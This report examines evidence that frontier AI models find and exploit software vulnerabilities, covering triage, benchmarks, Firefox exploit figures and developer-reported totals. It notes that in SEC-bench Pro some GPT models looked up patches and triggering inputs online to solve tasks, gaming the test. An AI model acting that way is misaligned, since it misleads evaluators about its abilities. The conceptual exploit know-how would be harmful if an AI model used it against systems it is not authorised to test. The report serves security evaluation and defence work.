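# Frontier AI models finding software vulnerabilities at scale: the evidence, disclosure practice and the dispute over hype

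## What a software vulnerability is and how a finding is checked

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to make it do something its owner does not permit, such as hand over private files, run a stranger's commands or stop working. Almost every large program has some. People have searched for them for decades, by hand and with automated tools, some to fix them and others to break in. Since 2024, the companies that build large language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code) have reported that their models can find vulnerabilities too.

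Those reports drew wide attention on April 7, 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview. That day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. They work for Anthropic, which sells access to its models and so benefits when those models look capable. How far to trust such a report depends on what the researchers count as a vulnerability and how each finding was checked.

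### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A hypothetical photo viewer opens files that each contain a caption, preceded by a number that gives the caption's length. The viewer sets aside memory for 64 characters, reads the number, and copies that many characters into the space. Its programmer forgot to check that the number is 64 or less. This omission is a bug, a mistake that can make a program behave in a way its programmers did not intend. Nobody would notice it with ordinary photos.

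Once people use the viewer to open photos from strangers, the bug is also a vulnerability, because a stranger can put any caption length in the file. A false length of 5,000 makes the viewer write far past the end of its 64 spaces, over whatever the program had stored next to them, and the viewer most likely crashes. An exploit is a file built to cause that crash or something worse, such as making the viewer run instructions hidden in the photo. The repair is one line of code that rejects captions longer than 64 characters. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same flaw as the running example in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, because errors of this kind dominate the collections of faulty C and C++ code that they examined. Programmers write most operating systems and browsers in these languages.

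In real software, years can pass between one stage and the next. A mistake entered the code of FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, in 2003 and was harmless until a 2010 rewrite of the surrounding code turned it into a vulnerability. Mythos Preview found it 16 years later, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model found a number of flaws that would let an attacker write to forbidden memory, many of them from across a network. After several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of these, because the kernel's other defences blocked it. It did succeed with attacks by users who already had an account on the machine. The number of vulnerabilities found can therefore be much larger than the number of working attacks.

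### The older ways of finding flaws

The oldest method of finding vulnerabilities is the audit, in which a person reads the code and looks for what its author overlooked. A good auditor understands what the program is for, which no older tool does, but auditors are slow and few, and they skip parts they assume someone else has checked. Carlini and colleagues suspect this happened with a flaw that remained in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. They argue that a model can go through even the files a person would skip.

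A static analysis tool examines code without running it and flags whatever its rules describe as dangerous. In the photo viewer, a rule against copying without a length check would catch the bug. The tool covers a whole program quickly, but it misses flaws that no rule describes and flags a lot of harmless code. Its success also varies widely with the type of flaw. Nong and colleagues cite tests in which older detectors found anywhere from none to all of the known flaws in a category. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compared three commercial-grade analysers with three language models on ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. The models, which are now far behind the best, rivalled the analysers at finding the vulnerabilities. But one of them, DeepSeek V3, raised the largest proportion of false alarms of all six tools, and all three models tended to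 give the wrong line for a flaw.

Fuzzing looks for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for abnormal behaviour, without reading the code. Fuzzers were finding flaws in bulk this way well before language models could. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) explains that modern fuzzers favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, and alter those further. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. It covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). Since 2016 it has helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026).

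Fuzzing still misses many vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how one of the company's security researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework on many Linux desktops, after OSS-Fuzz had been running on it for seven years. The fuzzing had reached only about 19% of the code, because someone has to write a small driver program for each part to be fuzzed, and few people had. A fuzzer can also run flawed code without triggering the flaw. In GitHub's example, a fuzzer runs the same function 1,910 times and never tries the one value that makes it divide by zero. Fuzzers also limit the size of each input and often allow only a few milliseconds to process it, so they rarely catch a flaw that needs an enormous file or several seconds to appear. To find those flaws, the researcher uses static analysis and reads the code.

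### What a language model adds

A language model can both read a program's code and run the program. Carlini and colleagues describe a set-up in which the model works inside a sealed environment that holds the program and its source code. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, runs the program to test it, and repeats this as often as necessary. It then either reports that it found nothing or produces a bug report and a demonstration. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools, starts many copies on different parts of the code, and passes their reports to another copy of the model, which filters out trivial ones.

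In the photo viewer example, a model could find that the viewer reads the caption's length from the file, check whether anything limits that length, then make a test photo with a false length and see the viewer crash. A fuzzer has no information about what a caption is, but it might produce the same photo by chance after a great many attempts.

Language models also write fluent accounts of flaws that do not exist, so a model's finding is only a candidate until a person has checked it. This check, called triage, has to establish whether the flaw is real, whether it is new and how serious it is. The true positive rate is the share of checked candidates that prove real, and it depends heavily on the type of flaw the model was looking for.

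### Why some findings are easy to confirm

Memory errors, such as the photo viewer's, are easy to check. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) introduced the tool of that name, which many testers now use to confirm them. Fuzzers commonly run alongside it or a similar "sanitizer". The tester builds a special version of the program that keeps a map of which memory it may touch, puts forbidden strips around each piece of data, and temporarily forbids access to memory the program has released. The program checks the map before every read or write. When the viewer tries to store a 65th character, it hits a forbidden strip, and AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the place in the code where this happened, so testers can confirm the bug without relying on the reasoning of the person or model that reported it.

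An alarm from this tool is close to conclusive. According to its current manual, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, users should expect no false positives except from checks on certain data containers. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence because, as Serebryany and colleagues acknowledge, a stray write can jump over the forbidden strip and land undetected in memory that belongs to other data. The tool has been very useful to Anthropic, whose staff sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of which proved real. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to check, so this result does not carry over to other types of flaw.

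An alarm from AddressSanitizer does not prove that a vulnerability exists. If a tester calls an internal function directly and gives it a length that the rest of the program would never pass, AddressSanitizer will correctly report a fault, but no attacker can reach it. Someone still has to work out whether an attacker's data can reach the faulty code.

Logic errors are harder to check than memory errors. Suppose a password-reset page never checks who is making the request. It gives anyone access to the account, but every memory access is valid and nothing crashes, so recognising the flaw requires knowing what the page was supposed to do. Fuzzing can catch some errors that don't involve memory. Google (2017) mentions an arithmetic error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but arithmetic results can be compared with correct answers, while access rules are often unwritten. Carlini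 and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including ways to bypass a login, but acknowledge that they have no near-perfect way to check these. A developer may also reply that the behaviour is intended, and then the only way to settle whether it is a flaw is to argue about what the software is for.

### Severity ratings and public records

Most severity ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how complex the attack is and what access the attacker needs first. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a data set from the research group Epoch AI, lists the bands as low (up to 3.9), medium (from 4.0), high (from 7.0) and critical (from 9.0). The score rates possible impact. Attackers may never exploit a critical flaw, and they may combine several less severe ones. The software's maker often assigns the score,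 and about 9% of the November 2026 records in Epoch AI's data have none.

The records belong to the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each CVE record has a number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. *Vulnerabilities*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that each record also ties the flaw to particular versions of the software. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and many of them are software makers that number flaws in their own products. A project on the code-hosting site GitHub can also publish a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), with or without a CVE record.

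Many real fixes get neither a CVE number nor a notice. A volunteer who looks after an open-source project may fix a bug without asking whether it affected security, and never write a notice. Recent findings are often still secret, because by convention the finder gives the developers up to 90 days before publishing. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also forbid an organisation to assign a number to a flaw that it does not intend to disclose, unless someone else has disclosed it or is likely to. Software that was never publicly available should get no numbers, which excludes a company's internal tools and flaws that it removes before release. When it is unclear whether two problems need separate fixes, they share one number.

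The count can also be too high. The Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, has since given them to thousands of ordinary-looking bug fixes. A CVE record also does not guarantee that outsiders can verify the flaw. Nong and colleagues cite earlier research in which 78.9% of CVE entries had no public demonstration. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of how much danger people were in, and the lack of a record is weak evidence that a model's finding was false.

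### Two meanings of "zero-day"

Anthropic said in its April announcement that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", meaning flaws previously unknown to the software's developers. Google's threat-intelligence group uses "zero-day" more narrowly, for a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 such flaws in 2025.

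Anthropic's figure of thousands for one model in a few weeks and Google's figure of 90 for attackers worldwide in a year measure different things. If a model finds a flaw and the developers fix it before anyone attacks, Anthropic counts it as a zero-day but Google does not. Google counts a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is ready, even if the developers already knew about it. Reading Anthropic's figure in Google's sense would therefore suggest thousands of attacks under way, while taking Google's 90 as the number of undiscovered flaws would make Anthropic's figure look absurd. Other definitions are also in use. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, warns that two people can agree to call something a zero-day without noticing that they mean different things by it.

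An n-day is a flaw that is already public and usually has a patch, but remains on systems whose owners have not updated. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to n-days, since attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

### Five claims that often travel together

SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), a trade-press report, combines four claims in one sentence: the model finds unknown flaws, writes exploits for them, does so across every major operating system and browser, and needs no person after the first prompt. The wider dispute conflates at least five claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

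1. Models find real bugs. A sanitizer's alarm or a developer's fix can settle this, one bug at a time.
2. The bugs are serious. This takes a judgement from someone who knows how people use the software, or better, a working exploit. The FFmpeg flaw was real and 16 years old, and Anthropic's own staff did not consider it critical.
3. Models find them unaided. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all their findings came without human help after an initial request. People had nonetheless built the harness and picked the software to search, and human experts checked the most severe reports before Anthropic sent them out. The search was unaided; the whole job was not.
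4. Models find what other methods or other models would not. When a flaw has survived years of fuzzing and audit, that is some evidence against the older methods. It has no bearing on whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaw, which one can learn only by trying.
5. Attackers will do great harm with them. For this, attackers need access to a capable model, flaws that they can actually exploit, and victims who have not yet patched. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage at first and expect defenders to gain more in the long run. Counts of flaws found cannot test that forecast; records of actual attacks can.

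## Controlled tests: benchmarks, planted bugs and simulated networks

In a controlled test, the researchers know beforehand which flaws the software contains, so they can count both the flaws a model finds and those it misses. A company that searches real code can count only the flaws its model finds. Researchers can also compare several models on the same task. However, known flaws are usually old and public, and the set-up may give a model help that nobody would have in a real search. In some tests the model receives a description of the flaw and only has to trigger it. In others it must find the flaw itself, or turn a known flaw into an exploit.

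### Reproducing a bug from its description

Anthropic and several other AI developers have reported scores on CyberGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 open-source projects and that the projects later fixed. The model receives the source code from just before the fix, a working copy of the program and a short description, typically about 24 words on the flaw's type, cause and rough location. It must produce an input that triggers the flaw. An attempt succeeds if the input sets off a sanitizer in the old version but not in the fixed one, so triggering some other bug does not normally count.

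Scores on CyberGym rose quickly. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, from OpenAI's GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. The system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. *CyberGym Benchmark*, a page on an independent wiki, gives the Mythos Preview score as 83.1% and lists 88.45% for Microsoft's MDASH in May 2026. MDASH is a harness that combines several models with specialised agents, has them debate candidate vulnerabilities, and automatically builds the inputs that trigger them. Microsoft later reported 96.55%, or 1,455 of the 1,507 tasks.

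That last figure is hard to interpret because some of the tasks are faulty. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as a perfect score. Epoch AI suspects the true maximum is lower still, because the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts. MDASH scored above 95%, so either that ceiling is slightly too low or the system found some of the poorly described flaws by trying many possibilities. Either way, the remaining few points are a poor measure of skill. CyberGym is not among the five capability tests Anthropic reports for a later model, Claude Opus 5.

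### Finding a bug without a description

Triggering a flaw that someone has already described is easier than discovering one. On CyberGym, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without one. Wang and colleagues argue that the two abilities are nevertheless correlated. They let GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects, and confirmed 7 previously unknown flaws found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5, which had also done better on the benchmark. This fits their argument, but two models are too few to establish it.

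*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removes the description of the flaw and gives the model only the code and the means to build it. Its 920 flaws come from 139 projects, with a median of about 613,000 lines of code. The model has to find a flaw, trigger it and write a fix that passes the project's own tests, within 90 minutes and $10. GPT-5.4 set off a sanitizer in 67.9% of the tasks and completed all the steps in 65.9%. When the researchers supplied the triggering input and the crash report, it produced a working fix in 87.1%, so finding the flaw was harder than repairing it.

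GPT-5.4's fix also stopped the researchers' chosen flaw in only 22.2% of the tasks. Usually the model had found a different one. Shi and colleagues count either as a success, which is reasonable for testing whether a model can find bugs at all. But old versions of software often contain several bugs that developers have since fixed, so a different bug is not necessarily new. The test also cannot measure how many of a program's flaws a model would miss, because a single crash is enough to succeed.

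*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a little more direction and tests it on harder software. Its 344 flaws are split between V8 (103) and SpiderMonkey (104), which run web pages' JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox, and the Linux kernel (137). The model is given the source files to examine, the class of vulnerability and the kind of error to expect, but not the cause or the trigger. It is not allowed to use a fuzzer. With 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 (58%), GPT-5.4 solved 134 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106. GLM-5, the best of three Chinese open-weight models, solved 13. GPT-5.5 did much better on Linux (77%) than on either JavaScript engine (under 50%), perhaps because a program can call the kernel directly, while a web script has to get a compiler into an unusual state.

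These results depend heavily on the grading. Lee and colleagues found that a CyberGym-style rule, which requires the fixed version to run cleanly, rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions, often because the fixed version stopped for a harmless reason or still contained a related bug. Counting every crash in the vulnerable version accepted incorrect solutions and raised Opus 4.6's total on V8 from 23 to 42. They therefore used a language model to judge the evidence from the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, and checked its verdicts by hand. The model was right in 99.1% of the cases it accepted and missed 2.8% of the correct solutions.

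ZeroDayBench (Lau, Sloot and colleagues, 2026) tests defence by having models patch flaws that should be new to them. It is much smaller, with 22 CVEs according to *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026). Each case therefore changes a score by over four percentage points, which is too coarse to rank models with similar scores.

In Anthropic's private test based on OSS-Fuzz projects, a model must find a flaw and then exploit it. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.8 produced at least a crash in 61.5% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 76.7%, and its successor, Mythos 5, in 80%. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but stayed well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The result suggests that strong general coding models are converging faster at finding flaws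 than at exploiting them, though outsiders cannot repeat the test.

In June 2026 Epoch AI concluded that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code still had room for higher scores. CyberGym-E2E and SEC-bench Pro do have room, but neither paper includes Mythos Preview. The claim that drew the most attention in April was that this model was far better than others at finding vulnerabilities. Because of these gaps, controlled tests support that claim less than they support the claim about exploits.

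### Planted bugs and false alarms

Most benchmarks reward a model for each flaw it finds but do not penalise false alarms, which take time to triage. Microsoft tested MDASH on code in which it had planted 21 bugs, and reported that the system found all 21 with no false positives. Planting bugs also prevents a model from recalling them from its training data, as long as they have never been public.

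Twenty-one planted bugs is a small sample, since a system that missed one in ten on average would still find all 21 about 11% of the time. Whoever plants a bug also decides what it looks like, and it may be easier to notice than one that developers introduced by accident and overlooked for years. Microsoft also tested MDASH on real flaws from Windows's past, and reported recall (the share of known flaws that the system found again) of 96% and 100%. People had already found those flaws, so recall on the flaws still hidden in Windows could be lower. Microsoft developed MDASH, chose the tests and owns the code, each of which gives it an interest in a good result.

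Dahiya and colleagues found the opposite when they asked six leading models to classify single functions in C, Java and Python as vulnerable or harmless. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 103 of 150 samples vulnerable. But the models could not run the code or see the rest of the program, and modern harnesses rely on both to eliminate false alarms. The researchers work for a company that develops specialised security models, and their own model came first, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. Their results are a good argument against asking a model to judge a fragment of code, but they provide little evidence about a system that must produce a crash before it reports anything.

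XBOW, a security company that Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview, tested several models on its private set of attacks on web applications. It found Mythos Preview weaker at validating exploits, that is, checking that a suspected attack works. This appears to contradict Epoch AI, which attributes the model's low number of false alarms to its skill with exploits. The disagreement may come from the type of software tested, since no sanitizer can confirm the logic errors that are common in web applications. XBOW also has a commercial interest in finding that models need help with validation, because it sells automated testing that combines a model with other software. Epoch AI could not confirm the details of XBOW's test.

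### From a known bug to a working exploit

Two benchmarks from May 2026 test the step after the one CyberGym covers. In both, the model receives information about a flaw and has to use the flaw to run its own code on the target, one of the worst things an attacker can do.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, with its normal defences left on. The model receives a description of the flaw and the developers' patch, and its score is how many of 16 steps it completes. The steps range from reaching the faulty line, through reading and writing memory that should be off limits, to running arbitrary code. Programs check each step with values that change from run to run, so a model cannot pass by printing the expected answer. Every model used the same harness, with 300 turns per attempt and three attempts per flaw, and the researchers combined the steps reached across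 the three attempts.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run arbitrary code. None of the other eight models managed this for any flaw, although each reached the faulty code for at least 38 of them. Four of those eight corrupted memory inside the V8 sandbox, a barrier that confines damage to the engine's own data, but mostly got no further. Lee and Brumley stress that they measured exploits on one fixed version of V8. A real attacker would also need an exploit that works when the version is uncertain and gets past security software.

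The lead did not last the year. In May, eight public models had failed to complete a single exploit in ExploitBench's common harness. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on the benchmark for that model. By December the benchmark could no longer separate the strongest models.

The larger and more varied *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and two hours to exploit it. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that it could read only by running unauthorised code, and a judging model must confirm that it used the intended flaw. With the main defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15.

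Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17%), but this rate understates its ability because many of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of them probably can. But when the researchers repeated the successful tasks with standard protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These protections include randomising where a program sits in memory so that an attacker cannot predict an address.

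ExploitGym also yielded some evidence about discovery. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, through a flaw other than the intended one. Sometimes the model noticed a neighbouring bug while studying the intended one. More rarely, it decided that the intended bug was useless and searched the program for a better one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might already have known of flaws in such old versions.

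Anthropic took part in both projects. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the work (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company supplied Mythos Preview to the creators of ExploitBench under an agreement and ran all the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley then verified the results. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a security company. ExploitGym has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academics designed the benchmark and its methods. Anthropic ran the ExploitGym tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

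The two accounts of ExploitGym differ on whether all models had identical prompts. Cheng and colleagues write that they did, but Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions. Anthropic's runs also used one judging model, while the others used two. That judge wrongly accepted 2 of 58 exploits in a sample that people checked. These differences could explain a few successes, but hardly the gap between Mythos Preview's 157 and Opus 4.6's 15.

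### What the Firefox figures measure

Anthropic's best-known exploit figure comes from its own Firefox test, which used bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4% in this test. The claim that it fell because Anthropic removed already-known bugs is wrong, because every bug in the test was already known.

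In the test described in Anthropic's system card, the model received 50 categories of crash and a copy of SpiderMonkey, without the sandbox and other layers that protect Firefox users. It made five attempts from each category, 250 in all. An attempt earned full marks for running arbitrary code and half marks for a controlled crash. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from, so Anthropic ran a variant without the crashes those bugs caused.

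The percentages appear only in the card's charts. *Firefox 147*, a web page about the test, transcribes them as follows.

| Model | Any success, all bugs | Full code execution, all bugs | Any success, without the two bugs | Full code execution, without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | about 0% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 7.6% | about 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 4.4% |

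Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code in 72.4% of attempts when it could choose among all the bugs, but in only 4.4% without the two easiest to exploit. If the test without those two bugs also had 250 attempts, 4.4% would be 11 of them. The model still made some progress in almost every attempt, but it usually stopped at a controlled crash.

The 72.4% shows that Mythos Preview could reliably pick out the most promising bugs and exploit them, which matters because an attacker needs only one working exploit. It does not mean that the model could exploit 72.4% of Firefox's bugs. Across both versions of the test, it turned four distinct bugs into code execution, against one for Opus 4.6. That count is a better guide to breadth than either percentage, though much less dramatic. Sonnet 4.6 did better when the two bugs were removed. Anthropic suspects that it had recognised them as the best candidates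 and then spent its effort failing to exploit them.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

Most of the flaws in these benchmarks are public, along with their patches, so a model's training data may have included them. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a model's success rates on flaws published before and after its training data ends. If memorization helped, the rate should be lower on the later flaws. Shi and colleagues found hardly any difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 19.4% of the earlier flaws and 18.8% of the later ones. The CyberGym paper likewise reports no statistically significant difference for any of four models.

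This evidence against memorization is weaker than it seems. GPT-5.2's success rate on CyberGym-E2E fell from 21.7% to 13.0% on the later flaws, and GPT-4.1's on CyberGym fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with so few later flaws to test, an effect of that size could still be real. Both models are also older than Mythos Preview. Memorization is less of a worry for exploits, since many of the flaws in ExploitGym have no complete public exploit.

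Testing models on flaws that became public after their training ended avoids the problem. Cheng and colleagues did this with 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The exploitation of these contracts came to light after January 1, 2026, and the training data of every model tested ended before then. The models had to find each flaw and use it to steal funds in a simulation, with eight tries per contract. Mythos Preview was the only one of Anthropic's models to succeed on all 12. The sample is small and Anthropic built the benchmark, but the test required models to discover flaws they cannot have memorised.

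A model with internet access can look up the answer instead of remembering it. In earlier runs of SEC-bench Pro, GPT models went online and opened the patch for the flaw they were supposed to find, and in one case downloaded the original program that triggered it. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks with network access and 106 offline. Lee and colleagues had also tightened the grading before the offline run, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from looking up answers.

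### How much of a score belongs to the harness

A benchmark score depends on the model, the harness and the budget. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of tasks in Anthropic's own harness and 5.4% in an open-source one that read whole files into the model's limited working memory. The budget can matter as much. Opus 4.6 completed 37.9% of tasks under the $10 limit and 62.6% without it. On SEC-bench Pro, it ran out of time on 208 of 344 tasks but solved a larger share of those it finished than GPT-5.5 did. Opus 4.6's CyberGym score has also been revised, and Epoch AI now uses 74% instead of the original 67%.

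The cause of MDASH's five-point lead over Mythos Preview on CyberGym is hard to determine, because MDASH combines several models and the comparison therefore changed both the models and the harness, the software around them. *CyberGym Benchmark* attributes the lead to the harness. To separate the two effects, Microsoft would have to run one of MDASH's models alone under the same budget.

ExploitBench comes closest to separating the effect of the model from that of the harness, since all nine models ran in one harness. The difference between 18 full exploits and none must therefore come mostly from the model. When Lee and Brumley moved GPT-5.5 to OpenAI's own harness, it gained one full exploit and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. Encouraging messages during the task had no consistent effect: GPT-5.5 got further on more bugs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse, partly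 because its connection failed more often. A good harness can make a capable model cheaper and somewhat better, but in these tests it did not raise a weaker model to the level of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI found that part of the public disagreement about the two models arose because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while others had tested the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Differences in harnesses and budgets also affect the index, which is one reason to take the wide range seriously.

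### Simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether a model can break into a simulated network by finding and combining weaknesses. Epoch AI records that by June 2026 the April version of Mythos Preview had completed the institute's "Cooling Tower" network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. On December 1, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the institute reported that both models had compromised Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every completed run without human help. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access.

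## What AI developers reported from searching real code

AI developers have also run their models on current software, where nobody knows how many flaws remain, and published their own results. Google's first report, in 2024, described a single bug in a database program. By June 2026, OpenAI had reported hundreds of thousands of findings. The early totals consist mostly of bugs that the software's developers had confirmed, while the largest later ones include many findings that no outsider has checked.

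### Big Sleep and the SQLite bug

In early October 2024, a Google system called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Big Sleep is an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a debugger. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's vulnerability research team, built it with Google DeepMind and ran it on the Gemini 1.5 Pro model. They believed this discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they heard of it, before the faulty code was officially released.

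The team had made the task easier by giving the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asking it to find related flaws, since there are often similar bugs near one that was just fixed. The bug the agent found was only loosely related to the change it started from. The agent's explanation of the bug was vague until the program crashed, after which it became accurate.

Fuzzing had missed the bug because OSS-Fuzz's version of SQLite left out the feature that contained it, and another fuzzing set-up used an older copy of the code. The team then fuzzed the right version for 150 hours of processor time and still did not find the bug. Even so, they thought that a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent at finding such bugs.

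In 2025 Google said its threat-intelligence staff had seen signs that someone was preparing to exploit an unknown flaw but could not work out where the flaw was, and that Big Sleep then located it. According to Techzine, Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly prevented the exploitation of a vulnerability. Outsiders can examine the flaw but not the signs of an attack, which only Google saw.

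### The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted bugs in real open-source projects. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final, in which seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. The 86% includes every bug that at least one system found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%.

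The systems also found real bugs, and DARPA put the number at 18 in August 2025. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund later organised checks of a list that had grown to 27. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers reproduced all 27, but not all of them were new vulnerabilities. Some were not security problems. The Apache POI project, for instance, warns users to expect any kind of error when its software processes documents, so it does not count an input that causes one as a vulnerability. Developers had fixed other bugs in the meantime, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one.

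Several teams kept searching after the competition. FuzzingBrain's system found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta, the winner, found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. These totals are small by 2026 standards, but maintainers have confirmed or fixed most of the vulnerabilities.

### Aardvark and Codex Security

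In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, a security agent based on GPT-5. It examines each change to a customer's code, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and proposes a patch for a person to review. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the agent identified 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, but gives no false alarm rate. It also reports that ten of the agent's discoveries in open-source software had received CVE numbers. Earlier that month, Google DeepMind (2025) had presented CodeMender, which focuses on repairing flaws and had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

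In March 2026 OpenAI renamed Aardvark as Codex Security and began to report much larger numbers. Over 30 days the tool had scanned 1.2 million code changes from outside customers and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI also said that false positives had fallen by more than half during testing, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell how common they still were. The number of CVE records from its open-source work had risen only to fourteen. That count is little help in judging the other 11,000 or so findings, because most customers' code is private and flaws in it would not get CVE records.

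By June the tool had scanned more than 30 million changes in over 30,000 codebases. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, while an automatic process judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The smaller number is better evidence because a person decided that each problem was gone. Neither number separates serious vulnerabilities from minor ones.

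### Five hundred flaws and three examples

Anthropic first made a claim on this scale in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. The company said that Opus 4.6 had identified more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in widely used open-source libraries, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Underhill, 2026). *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the model studying past fixes to find similar bugs that developers had overlooked. Some of the projects had been through years of fuzzing.

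Anthropic named three examples, in OpenSC, which handles smart cards; Ghostscript, which processes printable documents; and cgif, a small library for making GIF images. On February 20, Malcolm (2026), a subscriber to the public open-source security mailing list oss-security, reported in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that he had found no CVE record for any of the three. The fixes for OpenSC and Ghostscript were in the projects' development code but not yet in a release. He asked whether the maintainers disagreed about how important the findings were, and whether the hundreds of others also lacked CVE records.

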